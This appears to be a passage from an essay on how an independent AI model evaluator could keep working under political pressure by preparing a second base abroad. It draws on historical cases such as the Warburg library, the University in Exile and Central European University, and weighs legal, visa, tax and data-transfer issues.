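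The Rotterdam company did better. When its director had to flee, a secretary, Sophie Kwaak, took over and protected the remaining funds throughout the German occupation. The war had cut her off from the institute's leaders, so she made the decisions herself.

Fleck says that today's money-laundering rules would not allow the Rotterdam arrangement. Banks now have to find out who controls an account, so an evaluator would have to prepare openly. An honest evaluator has little need for the lost secrecy, since many already publish their donors. But hostile officials would know where the money was, and the evaluator would have to pass a foreign bank's checks before the emergency began.

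### A library, a faculty and a university

The art historian Aby Warburg built a private library in Hamburg with money from his four brothers, who were bankers. The Art Newspaper reports that the bank's losses in the Depression, more than fear of the Nazis, started the talks about moving it. Two earlier steps described in *A Moment in Time* (Whitaker, 2005) then helped: an agreement shortly before Warburg's death in 1929 that gave the American side of the family majority ownership, and a series of lectures that had brought British scholars to Hamburg.

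The Warburg library went to London as a loan rather than a gift because of tax law. Possible hosts in Jerusalem, Rome and Leiden wanted it as a gift, but a former director recalls in *On Saving the Warburg* (London Review of Books) that the family would then have owed a punitive tax on exported assets. A British group offered to borrow it for three years instead. Packing began on November 6, 1933, and by mid-December, 531 crates were on their way to London by steamer. The industrialist Samuel Courtauld paid for the upkeep.

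The library reopened in May 1934 with its books, photographs and most of its staff, but without the circle of Hamburg scholars who had used it. In 1935 the American Warburgs wanted to move it to New York, but others persuaded them that breaking the loan agreement would endanger their relatives in Germany. The loan continued for another seven years, and in 1944 the University of London took the library over, according to *The Warburg Institute, 1933-1944* (2016).

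The University in Exile was a new faculty of individual refugees at the New School for Social Research in New York. The school's president, Alvin Johnson, already knew many German economists because they had written for an encyclopedia he helped edit. The New School's *University in Exile* recounts that in April 1933 he set out to raise $120,000, enough to pay 15 scholars $4,000 a year for two years. He had collected only $10,000 when the industrialist Hiram Halle gave $60,000. Ten scholars were at work by October. Johnson could act this quickly because he already had a university and didn't need to relocate another one.

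Viktor Orbán's government passed a law that required foreign-accredited universities in Hungary to have a campus in the accrediting country and an agreement between the two governments. Central European University (CEU), which the financier George Soros founded in Budapest, had American accreditation, so it opened a small campus in New York State, as ICWA's *Central European University Reopens in Vienna* describes. The Hungarian government still refused to sign the agreement, and its chief spokesman called the campus building a "shack", according to Science|Business.

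CEU announced its move to Vienna in December 2018. New students started there in September 2019, while those already enrolled finished in Budapest. The move affected over 1,200 students and 500 staff, according to TRT World's *Students at Soros-funded university endure nightmare Vienna move*. CEU had already moved by the time the European Court of Justice ruled against the Hungarian law in October 2020, 22 months after the announcement.

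Central European University (CEU) kept some research institutes in Budapest after moving to Vienna. In 2024 it asked the Hungarian authorities to recognise them as a research site, so that scholars from outside Europe could get visas for longer stays. Approval came only in April 2026, according to Népszava's *Mégis visszatérhet Budapestre a CEU* (2026). Hungary has since changed government, and *A University hounded out of Hungary by Orbán reaches out* (Rankin, 2026) describes a possible partial return. CEU is not considering a full return, according to *A CEU nyitott a budapesti visszatérésre, de nem költözne vissza teljesen Bécsből* (Német, 2026). *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések* (Molnár, 2026) reports that the university was still discussing the question internally in December.

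| Institution | Ready beforehand | Lost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt institute | An office in Geneva and money in Rotterdam | The building, most of the library and, later, the founder's control | The Weil family |
| Warburg library | British contacts and American part-owners | The scholars who had used it in Hamburg | Samuel Courtauld, with Rockefeller money for some salaries |
| University in Exile | Johnson's contacts and an existing American school | The scholars' old posts, students and institutions | Hiram Halle, other donors and the Rockefeller Foundation |
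| Central European University | American accreditation and a small New York campus | Its degree teaching in Budapest | The university, mainly with money from Soros |

All four had at least one rich backer and money that the hostile government couldn't seize. But people remember these four because they survived, so they can suggest what helped but not how often a move works. Magnus Hirschfeld's Institute for Sexual Science in Berlin also had an international reputation, but Nazi students looted it in May 1933 and he never managed to re-establish it abroad.

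### What an evaluator could take with it

Suppose the fictional twelve-person evaluator decides to move from California to London.

| Asset | Can it move? | What needs a new agreement | What the law may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Those who are willing and can get visas | Employment contracts | Entry, under the host's immigration rules |
| Legal entity | Usually not; a new body replaces it | Almost every contract | A quick transfer of a charity's assets |
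| Money | Yes, if the banks and donors agree | Grants and bank accounts | Tax relief for American donors; payments, if sanctions apply |
| Test sets | Yes, as copies | Licences from any co-owners | Dangerous technical content; personal data |
| Confidential developer data | Rarely | The developer's written permission | The same, plus controlled technology |
| Access to unreleased models | No | A new access agreement | Models under export control |
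| Compute | Yes | A cloud account | Little, in countries friendly to the United States |

Staff are the most valuable asset and the slowest to move. Some will resign rather than move because their partners have jobs or their children are at school. A new British employer needs a sponsor licence before it can hire most foreigners, and the Home Office usually takes up to eight weeks to decide. An H-1B worker can normally stay in the United States for only 60 days after losing a job, and waiting for the licence could take 56 of those days before the worker can even apply for a British visa. If the move interrupted testing for four months and funders stopped paying during that time, salaries and rent would use up the whole $1 million reserve.

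An American charity that wants to become British generally has to create a new body in Britain and transfer its property there, because it can't convert directly. A Californian charity must tell the state's attorney general at least 20 days before it transfers substantially all of its assets. The fictional evaluator's fiscal sponsor would also have to agree to every transfer. A limited company in the European Union, by contrast, can convert into a company of another member state without closing.

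Americans can generally deduct gifts only to American charities. The foundation that supplies 70% of the evaluator's income could still fund a British body if it did extra checks on how the body spent the money. To get the deduction, smaller donors would need to give through an American charity, which would have to decide for itself which grants to make rather than simply forward the money to London.

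Test sets are easy to copy, but some contain material that American export rules cover, such as working attack code or unpublished technical detail about dangerous pathogens. The rules mostly exempt published information, but an evaluator keeps its best tests secret, so the tests it most needs to take are also the most likely to need a licence. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the California office can also count as an export. The evaluator should find out which of its tests the rules cover long before it considers moving.

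If an evaluator has studied conversations between chatbots and people in Europe, European data-protection law restricts sending the transcripts to countries without equivalent protection. The restriction may still apply after names are removed, because people reveal a lot about themselves to chatbots. The law restricts transfers out of Europe much more than transfers into it, so an evaluator might do better to store such data in Europe from the start and let American colleagues see only the statistics.

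Confidential developer data will usually have to stay behind. An access agreement may require the evaluator to return or delete it, and staff must still keep what they saw confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could show its most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would make a foreign base more practical. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so the evaluator could ask to read the records at those offices without taking copies away.

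An evaluator that moves abroad needs a new agreement with the developer for model access. While export controls apply to a model, as they did to two of Anthropic's in 2026, an evaluator in London might also need the US government's permission. If that government had just driven the evaluator out, it would have little reason to agree. The evaluator could still test released models through paid accounts, and getting compute would be a smaller problem than getting model access.

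### Keeping a second base

An evaluator can get most of the benefit of moving by staying where it is and preparing a smaller base abroad. The cheapest step is to keep copies of its test sets, software and past results in another country. However, if an American evaluator controls both the original and the foreign copy, an American court can order it to delete both. A university or another evaluator should therefore hold the foreign copy under its own contract, with a right to use it if the American evaluator can no longer work. Kwaak could protect the Rotterdam money partly because she had the authority to act when nobody could send her instructions.

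The next option is a joint appointment, in which an engineer could spend one day a week at a foreign university that might later employ them full time. The university would already have seen their work, and recent colleagues were the most useful to the scholars who escaped Germany. The two employers would have to agree on who owned any new tests, and the developer would have to approve what the university could see.

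An agreement to continue a test series is more ambitious. Suppose the fictional evaluator tests the newest models four times a year with the 200-task suite. A partner in Canada promises to take over if the evaluator can't go on, and runs one of the four rounds each year as a rehearsal. Running all four rounds with two employees would cost $580,000 a year ($20,000 per round and $250,000 per employee), a little under a fifth of the evaluator's budget. The evaluator could set that sum aside in the partner's country, to be spent only in an emergency.

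The rehearsals would also show whether the partner's results are comparable with the original team's. In a round of 2,000 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the two teams tested the same open-weight model and their scores differed by more than about three points, the cause would probably be a difference in set-up rather than chance. The teams could fix it while the original team was still there to explain its software.

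Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. This would help a partner who takes over a series of audits see, for instance, that a reassuring result about a monitor stopped applying when the developer replaced that monitor.

A second legal entity costs more but can do more. Accounting, filings and part-time administration might cost $60,000 a year, or 2% of the fictional evaluator's budget, on top of the salaries of two existing staff who would move there. If the American body closed, the evaluator would still have a working bank account, an employer that could apply to sponsor visas, and somebody able to sign a new access agreement the following week. The Frankfurt institute's Geneva office served the same purpose in 1933.

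The hard part is deciding how separate the American and foreign bodies should be. If the American board controls the foreign body, pressure on that board affects both, but fully independent foreign directors may spend the reserve badly, as Pollock did. One compromise is a charter that gives the foreign directors control of the test copies and the reserve only after a defined event, such as the American body losing its bank account or charitable status. An outside trustee could decide whether the event had happened.

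Having a second entity abroad gives little protection against a shock that affects both entities. If a single foundation funds both, for example, both will close when it withdraws. The foreign entity should raise some of its money locally, even if only enough for two salaries.

### Pressure from the new host

Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005, and it was one of the first academic centres to study catastrophic risks from AI. Its closing statement described growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of. Starting in 2020, the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford said only that it had considered the best structure for its research.

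The freeze is the most worrying part for an evaluator, because the institute could not save itself with money from willing donors. Some people connect the closure with an old racist email of Bostrom's that became public in January 2023. The email may have made the university less willing to defend the institute, but it can't explain a freeze that began in 2020. A disagreement with the host university was enough to close the institute, apparently without any involvement from a government or AI company.

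The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021, before the institute closed. It is still operating. Its independence may not be the only reason it survived, because it also had different leaders and a different subject, but its staff no longer needed the faculty's permission to hire.

The Warburg library's history suggests getting a host's obligations on funding, charges, the building and management in writing. In 1944 the University of London signed a trust deed of a page and a half that obliged it to keep the library "in perpetuity" and to maintain the institute as an independent unit. In 2007-08 the university raised the institute's annual charge for space from £283,000 to £711,000, almost three times the real cost of the services, according to an article in the London Review of Books. The article's author had fought the university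 as the institute's director, so he is hardly neutral. But in 2014 the High Court agreed with his side on the main points, ruling that the university had to fund the institute and could not levy the charge. The judge rejected claims that the trust covered the building and that a management committee should run the institute.

The deed still worked after 70 years, but the institute ran large deficits for about six years during the dispute, and the university took its reserves. An evaluator with a few months' money needs the right to leave, which is a faster remedy. Its agreement with a host should let it keep its name, test sets and unspent grants as its own property, take them away at short notice, and raise money without the host being able to block it.

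Governments that welcome an evaluator can also put pressure on it later, in ways that differ from country to country.

- Britain wants investment from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has cooperation agreements with all three. English libel law is also harder on critics than American law. A company has to show serious financial loss, but the defendant then generally has to prove that a damaging factual claim is true. Peer-reviewed articles in academic journals have special protection, which a report on an evaluator's own website would lack.
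- In the European Union, much depends on the member state. Hungary forced out a university with hundreds of staff, and EU law was too slow to prevent it. An evaluator in one member state can at least move to another without new visas for its EU citizens.
- Canada's tax agency began special audits of charities' political activities in 2012, and environmental groups that opposed the government's oil policy believed that they were the target. Parliament loosened the rules in 2018, but a later government could tighten them again.
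- Singapore has an active AI safety institute and strong powers over speech. A 2019 law lets ministers order people to publish corrections to statements that the ministers consider false. A 2021 law on foreign interference lets the government require designated groups to report foreign donations, which could catch an evaluator with American funders.

No government is known to have used these powers against AI evaluators. In Britain and Canada, courts and newspapers would make open retaliation embarrassing, while Singapore's government has fewer critics to worry about. The choice also depends on which local companies the evaluator expects to test. A country with no large AI developer has less to protect, though it may also have less expertise to offer.

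Moving abroad doesn't put an evaluator entirely beyond the US government's reach. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his email and that his British bank accounts had been blocked. Sanctions on a research group would be an extreme step, but an evaluator could reduce the risk by using at least one bank and one email provider with little American business.

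### Influence from abroad and the charge of foreign control

An American critic could say that an evaluator that moved to London would survive but no longer serve its purpose, because the developers that matter most are in California. METR's staff learn about Anthropic partly by sitting near its employees, and a foreign team that had to apply for a visa before each visit would learn less. The State Department's suspended visa policy shows how a government could make those visits uncertain. American legislators may also pay less attention to a group with no voters or office in their country.

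The Frankfurt institute's experience supports part of this. After it reached New York, it kept publishing its journal mainly in German to preserve a culture that Hitler was destroying, and Jay writes that this choice partly isolated it from American academics. The institute found readers in Germany after the war. An evaluator can't wait for a later audience, because a warning about an unreleased model is useful only while the developer can still act on it.

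Some foreign evaluators have still gained access to American developers. Apollo Research began in London and got a pilot inside OpenAI, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before their release. The institute has government backing, which a small non-profit lacks. A European base could substitute for that backing, because developers that sign the EU's code of practice need independent evaluators. A developer that ignores a critical report published in London may have to respond to it if a European regulator reads it.

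That influence would make the political problem worse. If a European regulator used an evaluator's report against an American company, the evaluator's opponents would call it a tool of foreign regulation. Moving to London would make the evaluator easier for critics such as the Foundation for Freedom Online to attack.

The legal risk is narrower than the political one. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign government, organisation or person. It exempts genuine scientific work that isn't political. Publishing a test result from London would probably not make anyone a foreign agent. But an American employee who lobbied Congress on instructions from a London head office might have to register under this act or the ordinary lobbying law.

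An evaluator with two entities can lower both risks by letting the American one decide for itself what to say in Washington. The evaluator can also publish the amount and conditions of every government grant it receives, and refuse any grant that lets a foreign ministry choose the tests or delay the results. It can test European and Asian models with the same methods it uses on American ones. These steps would not satisfy a determined opponent, but they would give a fair-minded senator a reason to keep reading the reports.

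On balance, an evaluator does better to stay in the United States as long as it can still publish freely and employ its staff there. The fictional evaluator would keep most of its influence with ten people in California and two in London. If the ten had to stop work, the two could start testing released models the next working day, and any colleagues who managed to join them would have an office to work in.
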